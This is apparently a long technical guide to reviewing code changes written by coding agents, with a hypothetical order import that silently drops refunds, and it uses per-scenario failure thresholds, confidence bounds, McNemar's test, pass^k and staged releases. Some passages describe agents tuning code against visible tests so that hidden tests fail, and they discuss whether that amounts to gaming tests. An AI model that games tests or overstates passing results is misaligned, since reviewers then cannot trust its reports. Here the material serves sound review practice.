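A replay at least keeps the mix of cases constant, because both versions process the same records. If an agent instead compares last week's failure rate with this week's, the mix may have changed too. A week with fewer failure-prone cases will have a lower overall failure rate even if the code is the same.

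### Broken cases inside a net gain

The overall rate fell by 0.4 percentage points, which is 40 fewer failures. Comparing the two versions record by record gives a fuller account.

| | New code succeeds | New code fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old code succeeded | 9,742 | 58 |
| Old code failed | 98 | 102 |

The change fixed 98 imports and broke 58, for a net gain of 40. Fixing 40 and breaking none would have produced the same net gain.

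In machine learning, a negative flip is a case that was right before an update and wrong after it. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), which studied updates to image classifiers, defined the negative flip rate as the share of all cases that are negative flips. For the order import, the rate is 58 in 10,000, or 0.58%. *MUSCLE* (2024) found that updates to language models produced more negative flips when the overall gain was smaller. It studied new models, not code changes, but its finding is a reason to be wary of small net gains in general.

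Coding agents often break things that used to work. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave ten models chains of 20 consecutive requests on real Python projects. They ran hidden tests after each request without telling the agent the results. In 23% to 43% of attempts, depending on the model, a later request broke a test that had passed, usually a test of the agent's own earlier work. In another comparison, 10% to 15% of attempts ended with every hidden test passing even though the agent had failed a request or broken a test along the way, so a reviewer who saw only the final total would have missed those failures.

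### Counting by cost

A failure rate counts every failure equally. In the order import, the change prevents 96 failures among ordinary orders and adds 56 among refunds. If a lost refund costs the company more than about 1.7 times as much as a failed order (96 / 56), the change makes things worse overall.

A dropped refund probably costs more than a failed order. When an order times out, the program raises an error and an employee can import the order again. A dropped refund raises no error, so the company may first learn of it from an angry customer. With invented costs of $2 for a failed order and $20 for a dropped refund, the total cost rises from $472 to $1,400 while the failure rate falls.

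The choice of unit can have a similar effect. *TDAD* (2026) tested a tool that traces which existing tests an agent's edits may affect. The tool cut the number of tests the agents broke from 562 to 155, but the share of patches that broke at least one test rose, which the paper attributes to a smaller number of patches. The paper argues for counting tests, because a patch that breaks 322 tests is different from a patch that breaks one. A reviewer might still care more about the one test if it covers something important, such as refunds.

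### Hidden stratification in medical imaging

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes the same problem in medical imaging. It uses "hidden stratification" for data that contain unrecognised subsets of cases, on which a model may do much worse than it does on average.

Their main example was a model that detects pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, on chest X-rays. They measured its performance by AUC, the chance that the model scores a random image with the condition higher than a random image without it. A perfect model has an AUC of 1 and guessing gives 0.5. The overall AUC was 0.87, but it was 0.94 for patients with a chest drain and 0.77 for those without one. A drain is the usual treatment, and 80% of the pneumothorax images in the test set had one. The model was worse at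 finding the condition in untreated patients, whose lives may depend on the diagnosis.

A second model found 98.1% of hip fractures but only 90% of the subtle ones. By the published figures, subtle fractures made up 6% of the cases but roughly a third of the misses.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compared three ways of finding such subsets. An expert can list the important ones beforehand and label the test data accordingly, but may miss some. Someone can look through the errors for a pattern, which is how the researchers noticed the missing drains, but a rare subset may produce too few errors to reveal one. A program can also group similar images automatically. This worked well on the chest X-rays, where drains appeared in 17% of the images in a high-error group and 84% in a low-error group. But on a set of bone X-rays, the groups hardly differed in the features the researchers were looking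 for.

*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) describes splitting results by recorded attributes as the standard approach and notes that it can't find problems tied to anything nobody recorded. Similarly, the order import results are easy to split by record type, which is a field in the data, but splitting them by time since the original order requires someone to think of calculating it.

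### Agents' results, split by task

Benchmark averages for coding agents also combine very different results. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) found Gemini 3.8 Flash slightly ahead of Claude Sonnet 5 on the 642 tasks of a repaired version of SWE-bench Pro, but far behind on the 51 tasks the paper classed as hard.

| | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| All 642 tasks | 94.9% | 93.2% |
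| 51 hard tasks | 58.8% | 88.2% |
| The other 591 tasks | About 98% | About 94% |

The hard tasks make up 8% of the benchmark but nearly two thirds of Gemini's failures. The two models ran in different agent software, which may explain part of the gap. Dan and colleagues also chose the hard tasks partly based on which ones certain models failed, so the set could be unfair to those models.

Splitting the tasks by difficulty shows a similar pattern without that problem, because people had rated the tasks in SWE-bench Verified by how long a fix would take. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) examined the 30 best public submissions. Among tasks whose tests it had not flagged as requiring unstated details, these submissions solved an average of 93% of those rated under 15 minutes, 85% of those rated from 15 minutes to an hour, and 68% of those rated longer. Only 45 of the 500 tasks were rated at more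 than an hour, so they have little effect on the overall score.

The slices that matter aren't always easy to define. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) found that no agent had solved 55 of the 500 tasks. Twelve of these had correct fixes of at most ten lines in a single file, as small as the fixes for 25 tasks that every agent had solved. The best agent found the right file in all 12 cases and edited it in ten, but solved none. In one, it tried to stop a value from changing, when the right fix was to keep the changed value from being saved. Patch size didn't distinguish these 12 tasks from the 25, and the researchers had to read the agents' logs to understand the failures. Some of the 12 may also have had unfair tests, which are common among the tasks that models fail.

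Two strong agents can also fail on different tasks. On 14 of the roughly 100 tasks in *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), the scores of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra differed by 40 points or more, with Claude ahead on eight and GPT on six. A team that switches to a model with a higher average may therefore find that it fails at some kinds of task the old one could do.

These differences between tasks establish that averages for coding agents can be misleading. They don't show whether a finished program fails mainly on rare inputs, because a hard task is different from a rare input. Finding that out requires running the program on many more rare inputs.

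### Adding the missing edge cases

*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia et al., 2023) added tests to HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short programming problems averaging fewer than ten tests each. Its tool, EvalPlus, had ChatGPT write inputs for difficult cases and then altered them at random, for example by adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list. EvalPlus discarded inputs that the problem didn't allow and compared each program's output with a reference solution's. This gave about 80 times as many tests.

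In one problem, the program had to return the elements that two lists share, in sorted order. ChatGPT's program sorted them and then converted the result to a set, a Python structure that doesn't preserve order. The elements happened to come out sorted in the original tests, but not for the lists [6, 8, 1] and [6, 8, 1].

The added tests lowered the 26 models' pass rates, with the largest drop between 19.3% and 28.9% depending on how many attempts each model had. Some rankings also changed, and two open models that had scored no higher than ChatGPT moved ahead of it.

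Researchers later did the same for repairs to whole projects. Yu and colleagues identified 26 SWE-bench Verified tasks with too few tests and wrote more. Of the 584 patches that had passed on those tasks, 92 (15.7%) failed the new tests. *SWE-ABS* (2026), a larger effort, generated tests for code that the existing tests never ran, as well as tests to reject deliberately wrong patches that had passed. Wu and colleagues report that its tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 previously passing patches, about 20%. They also report having to correct the new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks because the first version depended on details of the reference fix, so some of the remaining rejections may be unfair too.

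### Is it true that agents fail mainly in rare conditions?

The most direct evidence comes from *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026), in which agents wrote programs to a 1980s specification for deciding whether to launch a missile interceptor. The specification contains 15 geometric conditions. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed all 200 random acceptance tests. The researchers then ran these 48 programs on a million random inputs.

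Twenty-seven programs never failed. The other 21 did, but 18 of them failed on only 100 to 1,000 inputs in a million, and the worst failed on about 1%. A program that fails on 400 inputs in a million has about an 8% chance of failing at least one of 200 random tests, which helps explain why the acceptance tests missed these faults.

The failures were concentrated in two of the 15 conditions, both of which involve the smallest circle that encloses three points. Many programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is often but not always the same circle. Agents from different companies made this mistake in different programming languages, so asking a second agent for another program would not have been a reliable safeguard.

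Part of this pattern is a selection effect. A program with a frequent fault would have failed the acceptance tests, so the faults that remained had to be rare. But a reviewer is in the same position after all the tests have passed. The experiment used a single specification, random inputs rather than inputs from real use, and models that were current in the first half of 2026 or earlier.

The evidence is therefore strong that programs which have passed a modest set of tests can still fail in specific, uncommon conditions. The evidence is much weaker on how often this happens in software that people use. It comes mostly from vendor surveys and accounts of individual incidents, which usually don't give the number of cases in each scenario, so a failure rate can't be calculated. *SWE-ABS* and EvalPlus don't provide that rate either, because an edge case in a benchmark may be common in practice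 or may never occur. These studies also don't establish that agents are worse than people in this respect. In the 1986 human version of the interceptor experiment, most of the 27 programs also failed on at least one of a million inputs.

### Listing scenarios before looking at failures

A reviewer can get a first list of scenarios from the requirements. For the order import, these include the kinds of record the program must accept and the ways a remote server can behave. The list should follow each requirement through to what the user gets. *Probe to Generate* (2026) describes a Django task that changed how the function `escape()` formats text. The tests checked only that function, so a patch could pass without a necessary change to the code that uses it to process web addresses. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) found the same weakness in agents' own checks.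 In 75.3% of failed runs, the agent either left out a relevant check of what the user does or tested a helper or stand-in instead.

Each new condition in the diff defines two more scenarios, the inputs that meet it and the inputs that don't. For the duplicate check, the reviewer can add a line that records every import the check skips, then rerun the replay. The output would include resent orders, which the agent meant to skip, and 58 refunds.

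Past incidents are useful because a condition that caused trouble once is likely to occur again. But they include only faults that somebody noticed, so faults that are easy to overlook, such as a missing refund, will be underrepresented.

Scenarios can also come from combinations of conditions. In the early 2000s, Richard Kuhn and colleagues at NIST, the US standards institute, studied fault reports from several kinds of software. They found that one or two conditions were enough to trigger most faults, and that none needed more than about six. This makes testing combinations feasible. Four factors with three values each have 81 combinations, but nine well-chosen tests can include every pair of values.

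The refund fault occurs only when a partial refund comes less than an hour after the order. A suite that tests a partial refund after three days and a resent order after five minutes covers each condition separately and misses the fault. A suite that covers every pair of factor values would find it, provided someone had listed the time since the order as a factor.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested whether code written by agents still works when features are combined. Its 30 tasks ranged from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, but not the tests that combined them. For a database, for instance, the visible tests covered joining tables and grouping results separately, and hidden tests did both in one query. All the agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but Claude Code's pass rate was 43 to 48 percentage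 points lower on the hidden tests. The agents had spent many rounds improving their code against the visible tests, which probably made the gap larger than it would be for an ordinary pull request.

### Testing a rule on random inputs

All of these methods require someone to think of the scenario. Property-based testing requires less of this foresight because the tester states a rule that must hold for every valid input, and a tool generates random inputs to look for one that violates it.

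For the order import, a suitable rule is that every record ends up in the order system exactly once. In Python, using the Hypothesis library, the test could look like this:

```python
@given(order_histories())
def test_each_record_is_saved_once(history):
    saved_ids = run_import(history)
    for record in history:
        assert saved_ids.count(record.id) == 1
```

Here `order_histories` generates an order followed by up to three partial refunds at random times. It also simulates a server that sometimes times out, in some cases after saving the record, so that only the reply is lost. The server never times out more than twice in a row, because the program makes three attempts and it would be unreasonable to expect the rule to hold if all three timed out.

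The rule covers both duplicates and omissions. Without a duplicate check, a lost reply leads to a second copy and a count of 2. With the agent's check, a refund soon after its order has a count of 0. When the tool finds a violation, it simplifies the input as far as it can, so the reviewer would probably get one order and one refund a few minutes later.

Whether the test finds the fault depends on how its inputs are generated. If each refund comes at a random time in the week after its order, it has a 1 in 168 chance of falling within the first hour. A run of 100 histories with one refund each would then miss the fault 55% of the time. If half the refunds come within two hours, a run will almost certainly find it. The diff contains a one-hour limit, so the tester has reason to concentrate refunds around that time. The generator must also give each refund the same order number as its order.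 If an agent wrongly treats order numbers as unique, it could write a generator that never repeats them, and the test would pass despite the fault.

### Grouping the failures

A reviewer who has found failures can look for what they have in common, and the best place to start is the list of negative flips. The full set of 160 failures in the replay would mix timeouts with dropped refunds, but the 58 newly broken imports are all refunds that came within an hour of their order.

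Grouping failures by cause can also reveal a problem concentrated in one group of tasks. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, failures to keep shared data consistent between components made up 32.4% of the failures on tasks that were hard for every model, but only 2.6% on tasks that some models solved.

A category can account for a large share of failures without having a high failure rate. *Harness-IF* (2026) tested whether agents follow instructions and found that 77.1% of failures involved rules that required the agent to do something, while 20.8% involved rules that forbade or limited something. But the two kinds of rule had comparable failure rates, and agents encountered more of the first kind. The refunds, by contrast, are 38% of the failures but only 2% of the records, so the number of refunds can't explain their share of the failures.

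Automatic clustering may help when there are thousands of failures, but its mixed results on X-rays suggest checking the groups by hand. Grouping failures will also miss any fault that produced no failure report.

### Scenarios the agent doesn't see

If the reviewer gives the agent every scenario, the agent can adjust its code until each one passes, and the results are then little evidence of how the code handles other inputs. Wu and colleagues describe a study in which two older models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, repaired code using generated tests. Of the patches that passed those tests, 21.8% and 33.0% failed tests the models had never seen. After the models revised their code in response to the generated tests, more patches passed them, but the shares of passing patches that failed the unseen tests rose to 25.5% and 35.9%.

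Passing its own tests can be very weak evidence that a newer agent's code works. In *FeatureArc* (2026), 52.7% of the stages that ended with the agent's own tests passing also passed hidden tests of the new feature, compared with 50.4% of all stages. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) describes a web page layout program by Claude Fable 5.1 that passed every public test but gave the wrong size to floats, which are boxes that text flows around. Only two public tests covered float layout, compared with 22 hidden tests.

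A reviewer can therefore withhold some scenarios from the agent, such as the property above or a replay of records from another month. These scenarios must follow from the requirements, or a correct change may fail them. *Countdown-Code* (2026) warns that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones isn't by itself evidence that the agent was gaming the tests, since it may have made a mistake.

Withholding the scenario makes it harder for agents to repair faults. Cuadron and Gupta's agents fixed a tenth to a third of their failed requests when told only that verification had failed, and a quarter to a half when told which test had failed. One compromise is to start by reporting only the failure and name the scenario only if the agent can't find the fault. Once named, the scenario becomes an ordinary regression test, and the reviewer needs a new one to withhold.

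### Slices chosen after seeing the results

Anyone who splits results in enough ways will find a scenario that seems to have got worse. Suppose a change has no effect on any of 20 scenarios, and the reviewer tests each one using a statistical test with a 5% false alarm rate. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%.

Pinna, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing AI Coding Agents*, took this into account when they compared how often projects merged five agents' pull requests. Merge rates ranged from 84.0% for routine chores to 55.4% for performance work. Devin's overall rate was lower than that of OpenAI's Codex (61.6% versus 77.9%), but its rate for pull requests about tests was higher (64.7% versus 59.6%). This looks like the reversal in the order import.

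But the reversal on tests was one of 64 comparisons, about three of which would be significant at the 5% level by chance alone. Pinna and colleagues therefore divided the usual threshold by 64. Six comparisons passed, five of them about bug fixes, but the reversal did not. Claude Code's merge rate of 92.3% for documentation, the highest of any agent, seems to come from 13 pull requests. The agents date from 2025, and a merged change can still be wrong, so these numbers are more useful as a lesson in method than as a guide to choosing an agent.

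It is safest to write down the scenarios before running the replay. A scenario that the reviewer notices only afterwards is a hypothesis, to be tested on records other than the ones that suggested it. For the refunds, a line in the diff explains the failures, and reverting it should make all 58 work again. This is much better evidence than an unexplained difference in percentages.

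## How can a failure threshold be set for each scenario?

In the hypothetical order import, partial refunds fail 30% of the time under the new code, so a reviewer can reject the change without a formula. But if the agent corrects the duplicate check and the next replay shows one failed refund in 200, or none, the reviewer has to know how many failures are acceptable and how many refunds a replay must contain before a good result is convincing.

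A scenario's failure threshold is the highest failure rate at which a reviewer can still approve a change. The team should set it before anyone sees the results, because afterwards they may be tempted to choose a number that the results already meet.

### No failures, a limit, or no worse than before

The strictest rule allows no failures. It suits an invariant, which is a statement that must hold for every valid input, such as "the import either saves a record or raises an error". A single counterexample proves the statement false, however rare it is. The rule makes sense for failures that are silent, irreversible or illegal, but not for timeouts, because no import program can force a remote server to reply. Google's *Embracing Risk* argues that even for whole services, increasing reliability past a certain point makes things worse for users. It slows down new features and raises costs,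 and people barely notice the improvement because their phone network fails more often than the service.

An absolute limit allows failures up to a stated rate. Google's engineers manage services this way, with an "error budget" equal to 1 minus the service's target. According to Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services*, a service that aims to be available 99.99% of the time has a budget of 0.01%. Once the service has used up its budget, the team freezes changes until the service has regained some of it or the period ends. Urgent fixes for security problems or for whatever caused the errors are exempt.

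A comparison rule fails a new version only if it is worse than the current one by more than a set margin. This is useful when the current version is acceptable and there is no good basis for an absolute threshold. ACM Queue's *canary analysis* (2018) explains that Google's release checker tests whether the new version is "meaningfully worse", without establishing whether it is healthy in absolute terms.

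Comparing each new version only with the old one lets small losses add up. With a margin of 0.2 percentage points, ten changes in a row could each pass and together raise the failure rate by 2 points. A fault in the new version can also harm the old one, for example through a shared database, so both get worse and the difference stays small. Google's *Canarying Releases* therefore recommends absolute measures alongside the comparison.

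All three thresholds apply to the order import: no record may disappear without an error, refund failures have an absolute limit, and ordinary orders must not fail more often than they do now.

### Deriving a limit from cost

A team can work out an absolute limit from what it is willing to lose:

tolerable failure rate = accepted daily loss / (daily cases × cost per failure)

Suppose the company handles 200 partial refunds a day, each failed refund costs it $50, and it accepts a loss of $50 a day. The failure rate limit is 50 / (200 × 50), or 0.5%, which is one failed refund a day. The cost per failure is higher than the $20 assumed earlier for a dropped refund because it now includes the time employees spend on complaints. At $20 per failure, the limit would be 1.25%.

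How much loss to accept is a business decision, so whoever is responsible for refunds should make it, not the reviewer and certainly not the agent. In *Embracing Risk*, Google likewise uses a cost/benefit analysis to decide how much risk each service may run.

The formula works for losses that add up. It works poorly for a rare disaster such as a leak of customer data, where the average daily cost may look small although a single event could ruin the company. It also allows very high failure rates in low-volume scenarios. With two refunds a day instead of 200, the limit would be 50%. The company may be able to afford that, but customers would have a 50% chance of losing their money, so a team will probably want a maximum failure rate that applies whatever the formula gives.

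The old code doesn't meet the 0.5% limit either. It failed on four of the 200 refunds, and if its true failure rate were 0.5%, the chance of four or more failures would be less than 2%. A reviewer who applied the limit to every change would reject one that halved refund failures, and the company would keep the worse version. It seems better to use the comparison rule to decide whether to merge a fix and the absolute limit to decide whether the work is finished. Google's exemption for urgent fixes has a similar effect.

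### How many clean cases it takes

A replay with no failures doesn't prove that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper confidence bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For more than about 30 cases, this is close to 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

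| Cases, none of which failed | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 598 | 0.5% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The bound isn't an estimate of the failure rate, because code with different failure rates can produce 200 clean refunds. Code that never fails always would, code with a 0.5% failure rate would 37% of the time, and code with a 1% failure rate would 13% of the time. So a replay with no failures in 200 refunds would not show that the corrected import meets its limit. To show that, the reviewer needs 598 clean refunds, or about three days of records.

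When some cases fail, the Clopper-Pearson method gives the corresponding bound. This is the failure rate at which there would be a 5% chance of seeing that many failures or fewer. Statistical software calculates it as the 95th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters *x* + 1 and *n* − *x*, where *x* is the number of failures and *n* is the number of cases. One failure in 200 cases gives an upper bound of 2.35%, and two give 3.1%.

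The two-sided version of the interval leaves out 2.5% at each end. For the 60 failures in 200 refunds, it runs from about 24% to 37%. The lower end is more than 40 times the limit, so the agent's change fails whatever the exact costs are.

Requiring zero failures can reject good code. If the corrected import failed on 0.1% of refunds, a fifth of the limit, it would have only a 55% chance of processing 598 refunds without a failure. A larger replay can allow a few failures and still give the same assurance.

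| Failures allowed | Cases needed to show a rate below 0.5% | Chance that code with a true rate of 0.1% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 598 | 55% |
| 1 | 947 | 75% |
| 2 | 1,258 | 87% |

The team has to choose the row before the replay starts. Someone who starts with 598 cases, sees a failure and then extends the replay to 947 gives the change two chances to pass, which raises the risk of wrongly approving it above 5%.

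A result can also be too weak to support either decision. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes three verdicts for testing AI agents, and they work equally well for ordinary code. A scenario passes if the whole confidence interval meets the requirement, fails if the whole interval misses it, and is otherwise inconclusive. In the paper's example, where a scenario must succeed at least 85% of the time, an observed success rate of 90% is inconclusive after 50 or 100 runs but passes after 200. By this standard, 200 refunds with no failures are inconclusive, so the reviewer needs to get more records.

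### What counts as another case

Replaying the same 200 refunds three times gives 600 results, but if the code always does the same thing with the same input, the last 400 add no evidence. More evidence requires new refunds, and these must resemble the ones customers will make. If 598 test refunds all came days after the order, they could pass with the agent's faulty duplicate check still in place.

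Repeated runs matter when timing, random numbers or a call to a language model can change the outcome for the same input. The outcome of the order import depends partly on timing, since a retry succeeds only if the server has recovered by then.

Even so, repeating old inputs is a poor substitute for testing new ones. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) had AI agents carry out 507 business tasks, such as refunding part of an order or changing a booking, 20 times each. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of its 10,140 runs. The paper gives a standard error of 1.91 percentage points, compared with about 0.5 if the runs were independent, because runs of the same task tend to succeed or fail together. By my arithmetic, a single run of each task would have given a standard error of about 2.1 points, so the other 19 runs per task barely improved the estimate of the average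 success rate.

What the repeated runs did reveal is how consistent the agents were. The usual measure is pass^k, the chance that all *k* attempts at a task succeed, which *τ-bench* (2024) introduced for customer service agents. With *c* successes in *n* runs of a task, the estimate is the number of ways to choose *k* of the successful runs divided by the number of ways to choose any *k* runs:

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

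An older measure with a similar name, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. For a task with eight successes in ten runs, pass^3 is 56/120, or 47%, while pass@3 is 100%. Brooker (2026), in *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk*, uses a die to show how much pass@k overstates reliability. If success means rolling a six, a die has a pass@10 of 83%.

| Model in Li and colleagues' test | Average over single runs | At least one success in 20 | Success in all 20 |
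|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | Not given here | 47.53% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.70% | 89.35% | 10.93% |

Claude Opus 5 succeeded on all 20 runs for 47.53% of tasks. If every task had given it the same 66.5% chance on each run, that figure would have been about 0.03%. Its failures were concentrated in particular tasks, which is a good reason to set limits by scenario. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) found a similar split with three attempts per task. GLM-5.3-Flash got everything right on all three attempts for 31% of 48 tasks in one group and for none of 18 in another. With only 18 tasks, though, the upper bound on the second group's rate is still 15%.

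When a process has to work every time, pass^k is the right measure. A nightly job that succeeds 99% of the time has only a 74% chance of running for 30 days without a failure.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the estimate is valid only if earlier attempts leave nothing behind that affects later ones. The order import would break this condition if the reviewer replayed the orders twice within an hour into the same test system, because the duplicate check would skip every order whose number it had already saved. The reviewer therefore has to reset the test system before each run.

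### Tests that fail at random

A flaky test sometimes passes and sometimes fails on unchanged code. Bhardwaj cites research that puts flaky failures at 2% to 16% of all test failures in large software projects.

A common response is to rerun the test until it passes, which amounts to approving the change on pass@k. If the new code has a real timing fault that makes a test fail on 30% of runs, the test will still pass at least once in three tries 97% of the time.

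The reviewer can instead decide on a number of runs, run the test that many times on both the old and new code, and keep every result. If the old code fails about as often as the new code, the change probably didn't cause the problem, though the test or the program still needs repair. A higher failure rate on the new code suggests a regression. Twenty clean runs can still miss an intermittent failure, because a test that fails at random one time in 20 will pass all 20 runs 36% of the time.

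### Comparing two versions on the same records

When the old and new code process the same records, McNemar's test can assess whether their failure rates differ. It counts only the records that the change fixed or broke. If the two versions had the same underlying failure rate, each of these records would be as likely to be broken as fixed.

The change broke 58 refunds and fixed two. The chance of a split at least this uneven in 60 coin tosses is less than one in 100 trillion. Across all 10,000 records, the change fixed 98 and broke 58, and the test gives a probability of about 0.2%, but in favour of the new code. A reviewer who ran the test only on the full replay would have statistically significant evidence for merging a change that loses refunds.

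McNemar's test needs few cases to detect a one-sided effect. If breaks and fixes were equally likely, the probability that a change would break five records and fix none is 1 in 32, or about 3%. In deterministic code, though, a single record that used to import and now doesn't is already a regression, so the reviewer shouldn't wait for five. The test is for judging whether future records are likely to be worse off on balance.

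A result that isn't significant doesn't show that the new version is safe. If 20 refunds have the same outcome under both versions, the test finds no difference, yet the new code could still break up to 13.9% of refunds. A comparison rule therefore needs a margin and enough cases to support it. The failure rate can't rise by more than the share of records the change breaks, so the table of clean cases applies here too. To show that refunds have become worse by less than 0.5 percentage points, 598 refunds that worked before and still work are enough. (Refunds that failed under the old code can't reveal a newly broken one, so it is simplest to leave them out of the count.)

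Bhardwaj counts a drop as a regression only if it is both statistically significant and at least as large as a margin chosen beforehand. He accepts a finding of no regression only if the test had enough runs to detect a drop of that size.

This becomes expensive when each run involves an AI agent. Bhardwaj estimates that detecting a drop of 10 percentage points takes about 100 runs per scenario. For 50 scenarios at $5 to $15 a run, that would cost $25,000 to $75,000. These figures may be too low, because his formula for comparing two versions gives about 215 runs of each when the success rate falls from 90% to 80%. Replaying recorded orders through ordinary code costs almost nothing by comparison, so the number of suitable records will limit most reviewers well before cost does.

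### Fifty scenarios at once

With 50 scenarios instead of the 20 considered earlier, the chance of at least one false alarm rises from 64% to 92%. Bhardwaj uses the Holm-Bonferroni correction to keep the overall chance at 5%. The team sorts the scenarios by probability value, from smallest to largest. The first scenario counts as a regression if its value is no more than 0.05/50, or 0.1%. The second counts if its value is no more than 0.05/49, and so on until a scenario fails to qualify. The correction makes real but modest regressions harder to detect.

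No correction for the number of scenarios is needed if the team approves a change only when every scenario has been shown to meet its limit. Suppose the true failure rate for refunds is above its limit. The refund scenario then has at most a 5% chance of passing. Since the change can't be approved unless that scenario passes, the chance of wrongly approving it is also at most 5%, however many other scenarios there are.

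Requiring a change to pass every scenario can block good changes. If a good change has a 90% chance of passing each of 50 scenarios, it will pass all of them only about 0.5% of the time. Even at 99% each, it would pass them all only 61% of the time. A team can respond by collecting more cases, or by setting formal limits only for the few scenarios where failures are serious. It can also mark a scenario as inconclusive, rather than failed, when there isn't enough evidence.

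Release software can hide a failing scenario by averaging it with others. Spinnaker's *Best practices for configuring canary*, a guide for an open-source release tool, warns that if one metric in a large group fails and the rest pass, the whole group gets a passing score. It advises teams to mark essential metrics as critical, so that one bad result fails the release, or to put them in groups of their own. A company using such a tool for the order import would need a separate, critical metric for missing refunds.

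### When there aren't enough cases

Some scenarios are too rare for a replay to establish their failure rate. Driving is an extreme example. A little over one person dies for every 100 million miles driven in the United States, so by the rule of three, it would take roughly 250 million miles without a death to show that an automated car does no worse. Nobody can test a car over that many miles before every software update. For ordinary code, there are more practical options.

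One is a staged release, or canary release, in which the new version handles a small share of real traffic and the old version handles the rest. Google warns that the results must be split by version. If 5% of traffic goes to a version that fails 20% of the time, the overall error rate rises by only 1 percentage point, which may look like normal variation. In the order import, if the agent's version handled 5% of a day's 10,000 records, it would lose about three refunds, or only 0.03% of all records.

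Spinnaker also advises comparing the new version with a fresh copy of the old version, rather than with the one already in production. The team should deploy both at the same time, with the same amount of traffic, so that they differ only in the change.

A staged release detects large faults quickly but takes a long time to prove a low failure rate. The 5% share would include about ten refunds a day. If 30% of them failed, the team would have a 97% chance of seeing at least one failure on the first day. But collecting 598 clean refunds would take two months. Sending half of all refunds to the new version would cut this to six days but expose ten times as many customers to any fault.

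The team needs a rule for when to stop before it starts. For the refunds, the rule could be to withdraw the new version at the first failure and approve it after 598 successes in a row. A dropped refund raises no error, so someone has to compare the refunds received with those saved. The team can check the results as often as it likes under this rule, because only an unbroken run leads to approval. But if it restarts the count after a failure without changing the code, it will eventually approve almost any version.

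Frequent checking causes more trouble when the rule is a statistical comparison. Checking a test with a 5% false alarm rate five times at equal intervals raises the chance of a false alarm to about 14%. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) reports that developers at Netflix repeatedly checked such tests when they wanted to catch regressions early.

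Sequential tests solve the problem by demanding stronger evidence, so that the false alarm rate holds however often anyone looks. Netflix's test also stops when the two versions are "similar enough", within a tolerance the developer sets beforehand. In one case it took 11 seconds to detect a bug that prevented playback on several kinds of device. In another it took about 65 seconds to detect that videos were starting more slowly. The earlier method would have needed 30 minutes or more. These speeds depend on Netflix's heavy traffic, and Lindon and colleagues note that detection takes longer on rarely used devices. A sequential test still has to wait for cases to arrive, so rare scenarios take longer to test.

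The test compares the whole range of start times because the average can stay the same even when delays grow for people with slow connections, who are already the most likely to leave.

Wald's sequential probability ratio test, an older method that Bhardwaj uses, can save money on tests that involve an AI agent. It updates the evidence after every run and stops once the evidence clearly favours one of two success rates. By its standard formulas, telling a 90% success rate from 80% takes about 54 runs on average, roughly half as many as a test of fixed size.

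Reviewers can create extra refunds artificially, but Google warns that artificial traffic might cause a billing system to charge real customers, and that it doesn't reproduce everything that happens in real use. Copying live traffic to a second system is more realistic, but the two systems can affect each other if they share any data. Both approaches need an order system that is separate from the real one and can't pay anyone.

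Reading the code can also provide evidence that the records can't. Suppose the agent changes the duplicate check to use a unique identifier for each record. The reviewer confirms that the database enforces this uniqueness and that the import now handles refunds and ordinary orders with the same code. The 1.02% failure rate among the 9,800 ordinary orders therefore suggests a similar rate for refunds, which is about half the old rate but still twice the limit. The reviewer could merge the corrected change as an improvement and leave the task open, because three attempts are evidently not enough.

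This argument is only as reliable as the reviewer's reading, so a staged release with a stop rule is a useful check on it. Any refund that fails should become a permanent test. Anthropic's *continuous evals in ci*, part of a course on using its agents, recommends the same for every production incident.

There is little published evidence on how much staged releases help. Waze, the maker of a navigation app, estimates that they can prevent a quarter of its incidents. But Waze was assessing its own services, and the estimate appears in a Google Cloud article promoting the tool Waze uses.

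### Whether these numbers are too precise

A sceptic could object that the 0.5% limit rests on two guesses, the cost of a failed refund and the loss the company will accept. The 95% confidence level is only a convention, and a team that wanted 99% would need 919 clean refunds instead of 598. The confidence bound covers only chance variation in which orders were sampled. It doesn't allow for a holiday season in which customers behave differently from those in the recorded orders.

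The decision often doesn't depend on the exact limit. Suppose the company knows only that a failed refund costs between $20 and $100 and that it would accept a loss of $25 to $100 a day. The limit could then be anywhere from 0.125% to 2.5% of refunds. The agent's change failed 60 of 200 refunds, which is unacceptable at any limit in that range, while a version with no failures in 2,995 refunds would be acceptable at all of them. A version with no failures in 200 refunds would meet the 2.5% limit but not the 0.125% limit. In that case the decision depends on the guesses about cost and acceptable loss, and the person responsible for refunds has to make it.

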